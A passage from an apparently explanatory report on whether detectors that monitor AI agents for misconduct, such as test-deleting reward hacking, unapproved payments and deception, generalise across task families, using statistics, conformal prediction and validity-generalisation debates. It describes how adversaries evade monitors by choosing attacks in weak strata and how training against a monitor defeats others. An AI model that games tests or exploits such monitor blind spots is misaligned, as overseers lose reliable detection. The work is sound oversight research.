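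Nobody can measure λ without labels from the target, because λ includes an error rate on the target. With enough of those labels, the source data would be unnecessary, which is the extrapolator's circle again. For reviews, the researchers could argue that λ was small, since words of praise mean much the same for a book as for a frying pan. The equivalent claim for the monitor, that a single probe could recognise both deleted tests and unapproved payments, may be true, but nobody can confirm it from unlabelled emails.

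### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a better method can't remove the need for such an assumption. In one of their examples, the cases are closely spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all harmless, and the target contains only the even-numbered points, all bad. Each available classifier picks a cut-off and gives one label to every point to the left of it and the other to every point to the right.

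Cut-offs barely separate the source from the target, so the distance between them is tiny. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because no point occurs in both settings, so none changes its label. Yet a classifier with no errors on the source gets almost every target case wrong.

The general proof uses two possible targets with identical cases but opposite labels. The source data and the unlabelled target data are the same for both, so no method can tell the two apart, however much data it has. Whatever classifier the method produces, its error rates on the two targets add up to 100%, so it must be wrong at least half the time on one of them. A similar result holds for settings with a small λ but a large distance. Assuming covariate shift can't make up for a large λ or a large distance.

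The same problem affects attempts to train a better detector by reweighting the source data to look like the target. In one of the paper's examples, reweighting turns a classifier that is wrong about every target case into one that is right about nearly all of them. In another, which differs only in the target's labels, reweighting does the reverse.

Other bounds have similar weaknesses. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 bounds and found that 22 contained a term nobody could estimate without target labels. None of the original papers had calculated its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson calculated four on images of digits and chest X-rays, under favourable conditions. At first, all four allowed an error rate above 100%. Setting aside some of the training data to tighten the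 estimate made some of them useful. But the most useful one required knowing how many times more common an image could be in the target data than in the source data. The researchers knew the maximum was about 11 because they had mixed the datasets themselves.

A newer approach replaces λ with an assumption that may be easier to accept. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first in the source and disagree with it as much as possible in the target. Their bound is roughly

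target error ≤ source error + (disagreement in target − disagreement in source) + sampling term

The bound holds if, from the validated task to the new one, the detector's disagreement with the true labels grows no more than its disagreement with the critic. One reason to believe this is that nobody chose the true labels to make the detector fail. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) stresses that the bound's accuracy also depends on how well the critic finds disagreements. A critic that misses them would make the detector look safer than it is.

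### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a guarantee. Suppose a company has 52 real bad cases, as Anthropic did, and sets its alarm threshold at the fifth-lowest score among them. If the next bad case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 53 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most 5/53, or 9.4%, so the monitor has at least a 90% chance of catching it.

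This works for any detector, but it doesn't limit false alarms, so a poor detector would meet the guarantee by flagging almost everything.

The argument fails for email, because a bad email case doesn't come from the same source as the coding cases. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the guarantee with weights. Each case gets a weight w(x), the likelihood ratio, which is how common cases like x are in the target divided by how common they are in the source. In the ranking, tested case i then counts for

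w(xᵢ) / [Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)]

where x is the new case and the sum runs over all the tested ones. For the guarantee to hold, w must be correct up to a constant factor, and cases with the same x must behave alike in both settings.

One experiment used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections to test prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, the ordinary method's intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time on familiar data, but only 82.2% of the time when the mix of wing sections changed. Weighting the data to correct for this change raised the figure to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights.

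To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell the two sets of data apart. If the classifier gives a case a probability p of coming from the target, its weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). One of their classifiers was sometimes completely certain that a case came from the target, which makes the weight infinite, so they capped p at 0.99. This happened in about 2% of cases, but it would probably happen almost every time with coding sessions and emails.

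Even modest weights use up data. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a common rule for how many equally weighted cases a weighted sample is worth:

effective number = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If 42 of the company's 52 bad cases have a weight of 1 and the other ten have a weight of 9, the sample is only as informative as about 20 equally weighted cases. If the new case carries more than 10% of the total weight, the method can keep the 90% guarantee only by flagging that case regardless of the detector's score. This makes the method very cautious about unfamiliar cases.

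As with the reweighting formula, a guarantee about false alarms is more realistic than one about bad cases, because calculating the weights for bad cases requires a sample of the email assistant's misbehaviour. With only the false-alarm guarantee, a company would know how often its monitor will interrupt honest work but not how often it will catch misbehaviour.

### Rare harms

A monitor can have a low total error rate and still miss every case of rare misbehaviour. Suppose 0.1% of cases are bad and a developer has proved that the monitor is wrong about at most 1% of all cases. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are bad and the monitor may make up to 1,000 mistakes, so it could miss all 100 bad cases and also raise 900 false alarms.

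More generally, if a share π of cases are bad, a limit of ε on total error guarantees only that

miss rate ≤ ε / π

To guarantee that the monitor catches 80% of bad cases when 0.1% of all cases are bad, the developer would have to show that the monitor's total error is at most 0.02%. For OpenAI's "calculator hacking", which occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 turns, the limit would be 0.007%.

The Ben-David bound limits total error, so it would have this problem even if its numbers were small. A developer could apply it to bad cases alone, but would then have to measure the distance between bad coding sessions and bad emails, which requires a collection of emails known to be bad, not just unlabelled emails.

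### When someone chooses the cases

All of these averages depend on a mix of cases, and an adversary can change the mix. The monitor in the last section's example caught 95% of short bad runs and 50% of long ones, which gave a detection rate of 90.5% for coding. Someone who knew this could make every attack long, and the rate would be 50%. In general, if an adversary can choose any mix of the tested strata, the lowest possible detection rate is

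min over mixes of Σ d(z)·P(z) = min over z of d(z)

where d(z) is the detection rate in stratum z. The average no longer matters, and the relevant figure is the rate in the worst stratum.

An adversary can also choose strata that nobody has tested. In this section's first example, the company expected 30% of bad actions to be of untested kinds. If the adversary raised that to 100%, the floor would fall from 0.63 to zero.

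Choosing cases in response to the detector also undermines the other guarantees. Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption is harder to defend when someone is looking for cases that the detector gets wrong. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that standard covariate shift assumes a target distribution fixed in advance, which can't depend on the data used to set the threshold. An attacker who tries different prompts until one gets through violates that assumption. The paper describes a version of the method for targets that do depend on the data, but that version requires knowing how they depend on it.

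A user who hasn't seen the test results can still learn a monitor's weak spots by trial and error, and training a model against a detector can push the model towards whatever the detector misses. When an agent misbehaves by accident, no adversary is picking the worst stratum, so a plausible limit on how far the mix of strata can shift may be more informative than the worst case.

The lowest detection rate measured across several strata tends to be too low, because the measurements are noisy. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the bad cases in each of ten strata, and the developer tests ten bad cases from each. There is about an even chance that at least one stratum will show a detection rate of 70% or less. The developer should therefore use one set of cases to identify the worst stratum and another to measure its detection rate.

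The result could still be too optimistic, since an attacker doesn't have to use the developer's categories. A category with a 50% detection rate might contain one group of cases that the monitor always catches and another that it always misses.

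## How many task families must be tested before generalising?

A developer who can't say exactly how two settings differ may still hope that a detector that has worked on enough task families will work on the next one. The number of families needed depends on how much the detection rate varies between them, and a developer can learn little about that variation from thousands of cases in a few families. Psychologists have argued about the same problem for more than fifty years, because they test people on a handful of words or pictures and then draw conclusions about language or memory in general.

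### A few words standing in for a language

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates the problem with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, even if they had tested only those six words.

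In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Psychologists were treating people as a random factor, which means they regarded the people they tested as a sample, and their margin of error allowed for the next sample being different. But they were treating words as a fixed factor, so the margin of error covered only the words they had used, and they still drew conclusions about all words.

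Suppose 200 people read three nouns faster than three verbs. Another 200 people would probably do the same with those words, but three other nouns might reverse the result, since the difference may have arisen because "chair" is a common word. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect. Tests that allowed for variation between people or between words, but not both, could in extreme cases give false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Tests that allowed for both gave them much less often than intended when the words, or people's responses to the treatment, varied little.

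Clark thought the fallacy had probably done limited damage in the older research areas, where experienced investigators could judge well which results would hold up with new words. Few people can have that experience with detectors for AI agents, because the agents are so new.

### Broad claims and narrow statistics

*The generalizability crisis* (2020), by the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, extends Clark's argument to everything a study holds fixed, including its tasks and research sites. Psychologists usually word their hypotheses broadly. One of Yarkoni's examples is the claim that cleanliness makes people's moral judgments less severe. The statistics behind such a claim often treat only the participants as random, so the margin of error applies to a much narrower claim about particular stories and cleanliness words. A researcher can broaden the claim by modelling more factors as random, but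 each added factor usually widens the margin of error.

Yarkoni reanalysed a large study of eyewitness memory, in which dozens of researchers around the world repeated a classic experiment. Participants watched a film of a robbery. Some then described the robber in words while others did an unrelated task, and later everyone tried to pick him out of a line-up. In one version of the experiment, those who had described the robber did clearly worse, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing, but every laboratory had shown the same film.

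Yarkoni added a term to the analysis for variation between films and in everything else the study had held fixed. The data contain no information about the size of that variation, so Yarkoni had to assume a value. Yarkoni concluded that the study revealed little about verbal overshadowing in general even under very conservative assumptions, and essentially nothing under more realistic ones.

It's easy to see why with invented numbers. Suppose that describing the robber lowers recognition by 16 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points from the choice of participants. If the effect also varies between films with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error for films in general is

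√(2² + 10²/1) = 10.2

where the 1 is the number of films. The 95% interval then runs from −4 to 36 points, so describing a robber might even help. Recruiting more participants would shrink the 2 but leave the 10 alone.

Like the experiment with one film, HackTrace's coding sessions can't show how much a monitor's detection rate varies between models or between kinds of work, however many sessions there are.

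### The same results with three margins of error

Suppose a developer tests a detector on eight task families, with 500 bad cases in each, and gets these detection rates:

0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.85, 0.70, 0.52

The average is 0.85. If the developer pools all 4,000 cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 4,000) = 0.0056

and a 95% margin of about 0.01. That is a fair description of how much the average might change with 4,000 new cases from the same eight families.

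To treat the families as random, the developer can write each family's measured rate as

rate_f = μ + u_f + e_f

Here μ is the average over all the families of interest, u_f is the difference between family f's true rate and that average, and e_f is the error from testing only 500 cases. Pooling the cases amounts to ignoring u_f. The eight rates have a standard deviation of 0.16, so the average over families is

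0.85 ± 2.365 × 0.16 / √8 = 0.85 ± 0.13

The multiplier is 2.365, and not the familiar 1.96, because eight families give only a rough idea of the spread.

An operator who is about to use the detector on a ninth family needs a different range, one for that family's own rate. This is a prediction interval, and it has to cover the spread between families as well as the uncertainty about their average:

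0.85 ± 2.365 × 0.16 × √(1 + 1/8) = 0.85 ± 0.40

The interval runs from about 0.45 up to the ceiling of 1.

| What the developer wants to know | How the analysis treats families | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The average rate on new cases from these eight families | Fixed | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| The average rate over all such families | Random | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| The rate on one new family | Random | 0.45 to 1 |

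A company that needs to catch 70% of misbehaviour could accept the first two ranges. Under the third, the detector might miss more than half of the misbehaviour on the next task.

The lower limit of 0.45 is itself unreliable, because the formula assumes that the families' rates follow a bell curve, and these clearly don't: six are bunched near the top and two are far below. Repeating the calculation on the log-odds of detection, which keeps the interval below 1, gives a range of 0.28 to 0.995. A cruder method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the eight tested families and the new one come from the same source in random order, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the new family has a one in nine chance of scoring below the current lowest rate, 0.52. By that reasoning, a developer needs to test 19 families before the chance of a new worst result falls to 5%.

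Collecting more cases from the same families would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number from each of the eight, the margin on the average would still be 0.13. If the developer instead divided the same 4,000 cases among 80 families, with 50 in each, the margin would fall to about 0.04, assuming the same underlying variation between families. The range for a single new family would remain wide because the families really do differ, but with 80 results the developer could see how often the detector does badly.

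Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard way to express the cost of clustered cases. (A red-team evaluation is a test in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave.) If n cases come in clusters of m, their effective number is about

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

where ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. In the example, m is 500 and ρ is about 0.2, so the 4,000 cases are worth about 40 independent ones.

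If the families had varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.02, eight would have been plenty. The new family's rate would then probably lie within 0.05 of the average. But a developer has to test several families to find out what the spread is, and enough cases in each to tell real differences from noise. With ten cases per family, a detector that caught exactly 85% everywhere would still produce rates with a standard deviation of about 0.11. (The study of validity generalisation in job testing began with this problem.)

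Families aren't the only factor to sample. With F families and M subject models, and leaving aside interactions between the two, the variance of the average is roughly

σ²_family / F + σ²_model / M + σ²_case / n

Testing 80 families on one model shrinks the first term but not the second. That could matter a lot, because Cooney and colleagues' judge was nearly perfect on one model and little better than chance on another.

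### A study with 82 task families

Researchers rarely publish both kinds of interval for one result, but Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did in *Agents' Last Doubt*. They trained a controller, not a detector. It chooses what kind of step an agent should take next, such as asking the user a question, looking something up or making an irreversible change. Their data came from 82 task families in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools.

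In each of 120 different splits, they trained the controller on 60% of the families, used 20% to choose between versions and tested it on the rest. On average, the controller beat the best single kind of step, chosen with hindsight, by 0.0092, while perfect choices would have gained 0.1107. The standard error across splits was 0.0016, which suggests an interval of about 0.006 to 0.012.

That interval is too narrow for a claim about new families, because all 120 splits reshuffle the same 82 families. Running more splits would shrink the standard error without adding any families. When Liu and colleagues resampled whole families instead, the interval was six times as wide, running from −0.0005 to 0.0374. Intervals for two other comparisons became 7.5 and 7.3 times as wide, and all three intervals included zero.

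The researchers then ran the same controllers on 89 families they had not used earlier in the work. The gain was zero to four decimal places, and the controllers picked out the best step no better than chance for any of the four kinds. A reader who had seen only the first interval would have expected a small but dependable gain.

The unit of analysis also changed which methods looked good. Liu and colleagues tried several rules to stop the controller from interfering too often. Three of these rules raised the agent's overall score when the researchers averaged over splits but lowered it when each family counted equally, presumably because families with many tasks dominated the first average.

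Some results still held when families were the unit of analysis. The controller beat two rival methods by 0.15 and 0.14 on the agent's overall score, and the family-level intervals for both differences were well above zero. A sample of 82 families can therefore be enough to detect large differences. A detector study that leaves out one dataset at a time should likewise treat the dataset as the unit when it reports uncertainty.

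### When every family passes

A developer may care less about the average than about whether the detector is good enough on each family. The pass mark might be a detection rate of 80% at a fixed threshold. Suppose the detector passes on all ten families tested. If it would fail on a share q of all families, the chance of ten passes in a row is (1 − q)¹⁰. At q = 26% this chance is still 5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the developer can rule out only failure shares above 26%. For n families, the limit is

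q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Families tested, all passed | Share of families that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The rule of three is a shortcut in which you divide 3 by the number of families. Kaur traces it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 work on what doctors can conclude when no patient has had a particular side effect.

A single failure raises the number of families needed to keep the limit under 5% from 59 to 93. In the example with eight families, two fail at a pass mark of 0.80, so the detector could fail on up to 60% of families. These calculations assume that each pass or fail verdict is correct. That is reasonable with 500 cases per family, unless the rate is close to the pass mark, but with ten cases per family, many verdicts would be wrong.

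Ten passes can still be useful evidence. Kaur measures a clean result by how much it should shift the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that the detector fails on 20% of families or on 10%. Ten passes are more probable if the share is 10%, by a factor of

(0.90 / 0.80)¹⁰ = 3.2

so the odds move from even to about three to one in favour of the better detector. For a choice between 2% and 1%, the factor is only 1.11. The rarer the failures, the less a developer learns from not seeing any.

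Kaur also makes the required evidence depend on how harmful a mistake would be. If relying on the worse detector would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, the clean result has to shift them by a factor of 100. That takes 40 families when the choice is between 20% and 10%. A company may therefore need far fewer families for an email assistant that drafts replies than for an assistant that makes payments.

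### Families that nobody drew at random

This arithmetic assumes that the tested families are a random sample of those where the detector will be used, which they almost never are. A task family gets into a benchmark because someone could stage the misbehaviour, check the labels and afford to run it. Coding tasks with automatic tests are popular partly because a program can verify that the agent cheated, while there is no equally easy way to check whether an assistant forwarded an email it should have kept private.

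Suppose a company's agents work on 100 task families, and researchers can easily stage misbehaviour in 60 of them. The detector passes on all 60 because the misbehaviour is blatant, but it fails on the other 40. If the company tests 59 of the easy families, the detector passes every time, and the formula puts the share of failures below 5% when it is actually 40%. Testing the last easy family wouldn't reveal the mistake.

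This example meets only one of Kaur's three requirements for inferring behaviour in use from a test. It has statistical sufficiency, meaning the sample is large enough to separate a real difference from noise, but it lacks distributional validity because the test cases don't represent the cases in use. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test cases to those in use, a test that finds no harm puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use, since the harm could be concentrated in cases the test almost never includes.

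The third requirement is structural generalisation. A pass must be evidence that the system has a lasting property, not just that it has learned to pass that test. Kaur's example is a model that refuses a harmful request in one form but accepts it in the past tense, in another language or as role-play. The equivalent failure for a detector would be catching deleted tests only because the word "delete" appears in the command. A developer could test for this by having agents commit the same misconduct in several ways.

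Kaur's requirements apply to tests of models, but the paper's evidence about those requirements concerns prompts. The paper compared two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The comparison covers ordinary use, and the benchmarks might be closer to real attacks. But the two benchmarks also appeared to sample from a narrow and partly overlapping range of prompts, so a developer who used both would have fewer than two independent sources.

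Variants of one task are likely to succeed or fail together, so a developer who split each of ten families into six variants and reported 60 passes would overstate the evidence. Kaur similarly warns that a red-teaming expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last response, has run only one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different person or random seed, and carrying nothing over.

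### Is there a population of tasks to sample from?

Yarkoni's argument met strong resistance among psychologists, and their objections are relevant to detectors too. Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, argue that nobody can define the full set of ways to test a psychological concept, so nobody can sample from it. They add that a hypothetical concept is more than the set of procedures used to measure it.

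A claim such as "the detector catches deception" is hard to support by testing a random sample of task families, because there is no list of all the ways to deceive, and people and models will invent new ones. A narrower claim about one company's email assistant over the next month is easier to support. The company can list the tasks the assistant has been doing, sort them into families and pick some at random. It still can't list all the ways the assistant might misbehave on those tasks. Random sampling can therefore support a claim about familiar kinds of misconduct across a known range of work, and the developer should word the claim that narrowly.

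Lakens had raised a broader objection in an earlier review of Yarkoni's draft, arguing that psychologists test theories rather than infer general laws from samples. They propose a theory, derive a prediction and see whether it survives a test it could have failed. On this view, the theory is tentative and everyone expects it to be wrong in places, so its scope needn't match the range of the data. Lakens also complained that Yarkoni's approach has no stopping point. Temperature, the experimenter and the day of the week might all affect a result, and allowing for every such factor would leave too much uncertainty to learn anything.

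The title of Yarkoni's reply, *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* (2020), suggests that a researcher who uses inferential statistics is already generalising from a sample to something larger. So is a developer who reports a detection rate of 0.85 ± 0.01. The margin turns a record that the detector caught 3,400 of 4,000 cases into a claim about cases that nobody has tested, so it matters which untested cases the claim covers.

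Yarkoni's reply applies more strongly to detectors than to psychological theories. A psychologist can treat a theory as provisional until the next experiment, but a company relies on a monitor's error rates from the first day of use, and passing a hard test doesn't establish what those rates are.

The objection about stopping points is a good one, but measurements can partly answer it. Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction affected their deception probes far more than the subject of the training facts did. A study of similar probes could therefore reasonably keep the subject fixed and sample many wordings. Lakens makes a similar point about perception research, where scientists may assume one person's eye is much like another's.

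Under Lakens's approach, the developer would first write down a prediction that could easily turn out wrong, for example that the coding monitor will catch at least 70% of unapproved payments at its old threshold, and then look for the task family most likely to defeat it. One failure there could answer the question of generalisation sooner than testing 59 convenient families would. A pass would be encouraging only if the developer had good reason to expect the monitor to fail there.

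*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories*, a commentary by Donkin and colleagues, argues that generality comes from a theory that explains what different cases have in common, not from the number of contexts tested. Repeated observation is an especially poor guide in psychology because people behave differently once they learn something new. Language models change too. For instance, training a model against one monitor can leave other monitors no better than chance, even when the tasks stay the same.

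By this standard, a detector study would need to explain why the signal should appear wherever the misconduct does. A developer might propose that an agent can't hide an unapproved payment without representing somewhere in its activations that the payment lacks approval, and that the probe detects this representation. The developer can test this by checking that the probe responds when approval is missing, even if the agent's words are identical to those in an approved case, and that it does not respond when an approved payment sounds suspicious. Passing such checks in a few very different task families would be better grounds for trusting the probe on the next one than a long run of passes with no explanation.

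Nobody yet has a theory of this kind that covers misconduct in general, and the evidence on lying suggests that models' internal signals differ between kinds of lie. Without such a theory, developers must still choose how many task families to test, and they can at least use the sampling arithmetic to see how much uncertainty each choice leaves.

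## Can similarity to a tested task replace a new test?

A developer who has tested a detector on coding agents may want to skip testing it on another task that looks similar. Employers have wanted to skip checking their hiring tests for decades, because each check means giving the test to many people and then seeing how well they do the job. US regulators let an employer rely on a study of a job elsewhere if the employer could show that the two jobs were alike. Some psychologists argued that employers often didn't need to show this, because the tests worked about equally well in most jobs.

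### Borrowing evidence from a similar job

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) tell US employers how to justify a hiring test that people of one race or sex pass much less often than others. The usual evidence is a validity study, which compares people's test scores with a measure of their job performance. Section 7B, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), lets an employer use someone else's study if it clearly shows that the test is valid and if workers in both jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviours. The employer must show this similarity through a job analysis of each job, which is a systematic description of what workers do. Section 7B also requires evidence about fairness, and section 7D rules out a borrowed study if some other variable is likely to affect validity significantly.

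A shared job title isn't enough to show that a test validated for one job will work for another. One office assistant may type all day while another greets visitors, so a typing test that works for the first job may be useless for the second. The Guidelines' section *No assumption of validity* also bars employers from inferring that a test works from its name, its reputation or its publisher's advertising.

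By this standard, a developer could apply a coding monitor's results to another company's coding agent if both agents did the same kind of work and could cheat in the same ways. The results wouldn't cover the email assistant. A developer also couldn't assume from the name "deception probe" that a probe detects deception in general.

The Guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that they were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed them from its hiring regulations, and the National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to take final action in November 2026 to rescind its own version. The legal objection is to holding employers liable for unequal outcomes, not to the rule about similar jobs, and OPM still requires a sound job analysis.

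### Measuring how much validity varies

In 1977, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter challenged the idea that an employment test validated for one job can be relied on only for similar jobs. Many of their colleagues believed that a test's validity depended on the workplace, because studies in different workplaces gave different results. But Schmidt (1993) explains that sampling error alone would make small studies disagree widely, so a small local study can't accurately measure validity even in its own workplace.

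Validity generalisation combines many studies to find out whether a test predicts job performance regardless of the setting. Employers care about the answer for economic and legal reasons (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011). Validity means the correlation between test scores and job performance. Suppose many studies of one test, with 70 workers each, find correlations that average 0.25 and have a standard deviation of 0.15.

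The analyst starts by removing the variation due to chance. If the true correlation were 0.25 everywhere, the results would still have a variance of about

(1 − r²)² / (n − 1) = (1 − 0.25²)² / 69 = 0.0127

where r is the average correlation and n the number of workers in each study. The observed variance is 0.15², or 0.0225, so chance explains 57% of it. The remaining variance is 0.0098, which is a standard deviation of 0.099.

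The next correction is for unreliable measures of performance. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this noise lowers the correlation. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, where 1 would mean no noise, the analyst divides by the square root of that figure:

0.25 / √0.60 = 0.323

Then comes range restriction. If a company hires only people with high scores, its employees' scores vary less than its applicants' scores, which also lowers the correlation. When the standard deviation among applicants is U times that among employees, the corrected value is

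U·r / √[1 + r²·(U² − 1)]

With U = 1.5, the correlation rises from 0.323 to 0.46. These corrections stretch the remaining differences between settings in about the same proportion, so their standard deviation rises from 0.099 to 0.18. (A full analysis would also allow for differences between studies in reliability and range restriction.)

The analyst can now calculate an 80% credibility interval:

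0.46 ± 1.28 × 0.18 = 0.23 to 0.69

If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 80% of settings fall within this range and 90% are above its lower end. Like the prediction interval for a ninth task family, this range describes one new setting rather than the average. If the lower end is well above zero, supporters of the method conclude that an employer can use the test without a local study.

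A developer can take the first of these steps with detection rates. In the earlier example with eight task families, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only 0.016 between families, but the observed figure was 0.16, so almost all of the variation is real. Many of the differences measured between real settings, such as the gap between Fomin's probes on two models, are also too big to be noise.

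### A correction that went too far

In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter estimated the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51. A 2022 reanalysis lowered this to 0.31, mostly because it used the correction for range restriction differently. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain what they think went wrong.

Estimates of range restriction came mostly from studies that tested applicants and later measured the performance of those hired. But about 80% of all the studies tested people who already had the job. Their employers had almost never used the test to hire them, so their scores probably varied nearly as much as applicants' scores. Earlier analysts had applied the large correction to both kinds of study. In the example above, leaving out that correction would lower the estimate from 0.46 back to 0.32.

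The new estimate for cognitive tests has a standard deviation of 0.14 between settings, which puts the lower end of the credibility interval at 0.13. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2024) combined 153 samples from this century and found a corrected validity of 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.11, which would put the lower end at about 0.08. One proposed explanation for the drop is that the older data came largely from manufacturing, while jobs now involve more teamwork, in which case the old average described a mix of jobs that no longer exists.

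Other psychologists have objected to the reanalysis. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) describes conditions under which range restriction matters even among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, for example if a company hired at most one applicant in ten using something that correlates above 0.70 with the test, but they doubt that many of the studies were like this. Their reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), supports making the correction whenever the necessary information exists and accepts a modest underestimate when it doesn't. *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (Ones and Viswesvaran) defends correcting studies of existing employees. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (Kulikowski) argues that the reanalysis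 should also have taken job complexity into account.

The answer also depends on how researchers measure performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a US Army project in which cognitive ability had a validity of 0.15 for ratings by supervisors and peers, but 0.65 for general soldiering proficiency. The dispute continues, and six of the critics jointly published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* in 2025.

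Detector tests have a selection problem too, but it probably raises scores instead of lowering them. Researchers often remove borderline cases or avoid creating them, as Hopkins and colleagues and Martin and Roger did. This makes bad and harmless cases easier to tell apart in the test than they will be in use, so a correction should lower the score. To calculate the correction, a developer would need to know how many borderline cases the email assistant produces. Taking a correction factor from a different benchmark would repeat the mistake that Sackett and colleagues found.

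Their advice on choosing between tests is easier to adopt. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, have an average validity of 0.42. Questionnaires about applicants' backgrounds, scored by which answers have predicted performance, average 0.38. But the lower end of the credibility interval is 0.18 for the interviews and 0.26 for the questionnaires, so a cautious employer might prefer the questionnaires. A company that needs a detector for an unfamiliar task could likewise choose one with slightly lower average performance if it does better in the worst tenth of settings.

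### What a task analysis would list

Detectors have no standard equivalent of a job analysis, but evaluators could start from employment law. The Code of Federal Regulations requires an employer that relies on a study done elsewhere to document the jobs, the relevance of the performance measure, any other important variables and how it will use the test. Reynolds recommends that evaluators also use past failures and knowledge of the field to list "defeaters", specific differences that could change a result. A useful analysis for a detector would cover at least the misbehaviour, where evidence of it appears, the harmless cases that resemble it and the information the detector receives.

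| | Coding agent | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the misbehaviour is | Passing the tests without doing the work | Paying a bill that nobody approved |
| Where it shows | Often in a single edit or command | In a mismatch between a payment and earlier messages |
| Harmless cases that resemble it | Deleting an obsolete test because the user asked | Paying a regular bill under a standing instruction |
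| What the detector must see | The request and the agent's edits | The payment and any message that approves it |

At a general level the two kinds of misbehaviour look alike, since each agent does something its user wouldn't accept. The other rows show why a coding monitor might fail on payments. In coding, the action alone may be suspicious enough to raise an alarm. But an approved payment and an unapproved one can be identical, so the monitor has to find out whether anyone gave permission.

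What a monitor can detect depends on its inputs. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code doesn't receive the output of tools. If a company used a monitor with the same inputs on the email assistant, it would receive the same input whether or not a manager had approved a bill by email, because the approval would appear only in the output of the tool that reads the inbox. The monitor would also have trouble detecting the payment to the wrong Zhang Wei, because the three matching contacts appeared only in search results.

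A developer can discover this kind of failure without any labelled emails by checking whether the monitor receives the evidence it needs. Passing this check doesn't show that the monitor works, because it may receive all the evidence and still fail to use it.

### Similar to a person, different to a detector

A detector responds to whatever features helped it during training, and these may differ from the meaning people use to compare tasks. Suppose a monitor trained to catch faked test results has learned to react to commands that delete files. It would miss a forged receipt because nothing gets deleted, even though a developer might reasonably consider the two tasks similar, since both involve false evidence. It might also raise an alarm when an email assistant clears out a spam folder, which no developer would consider similar to cheating.

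Employers face less of this problem because a work-sample test has applicants do part of the job, so an analyst comparing two jobs is looking at roughly the behaviour that the test measures. Sackett and colleagues found that tests specific to a job, including structured interviews and work samples, tended to predict performance better than general measures of ability or personality. A developer, by contrast, can describe two kinds of misbehaviour perfectly and still not know which of their features the detector responds to.

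In the lie-detection experiments, surface resemblance predicted transfer better than Hopkins and colleagues' own categories did. This suggests that a task analysis should include features that seem irrelevant to the misconduct, such as length, format and typical wording.

Developers could test their judgement of similarity on tasks they already have labels for. With eight task families, there are 56 ways to train a detector on one family and test it on another. Several people could write a task analysis for each family, without seeing any detector's results, and predict how much performance a detector would lose in each of the 56 transfers. They should predict each direction separately, because a detector trained on subtle cheating might catch blatant cheating even if one trained on blatant cheating misses subtle cheating. If the predictions were poor, the same people's opinion that email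 resembles coding would be a bad reason to skip a test. Good predictions would be encouraging, though eight families are a small sample and a different detector might use different features.

### Sound studies that do not add up

Similarity can also mislead when a developer relies on it several times in a row. The developer might reuse a monitor tested on coding agents for agents that run deployment scripts, then for agents that run billing scripts, and then for an assistant that pays bills by email. Each step may look reasonable, but the last task has little in common with the first. If the developer accepts a loss of ten percentage points at each step, a detection rate of 90% could fall to 60% after three steps.

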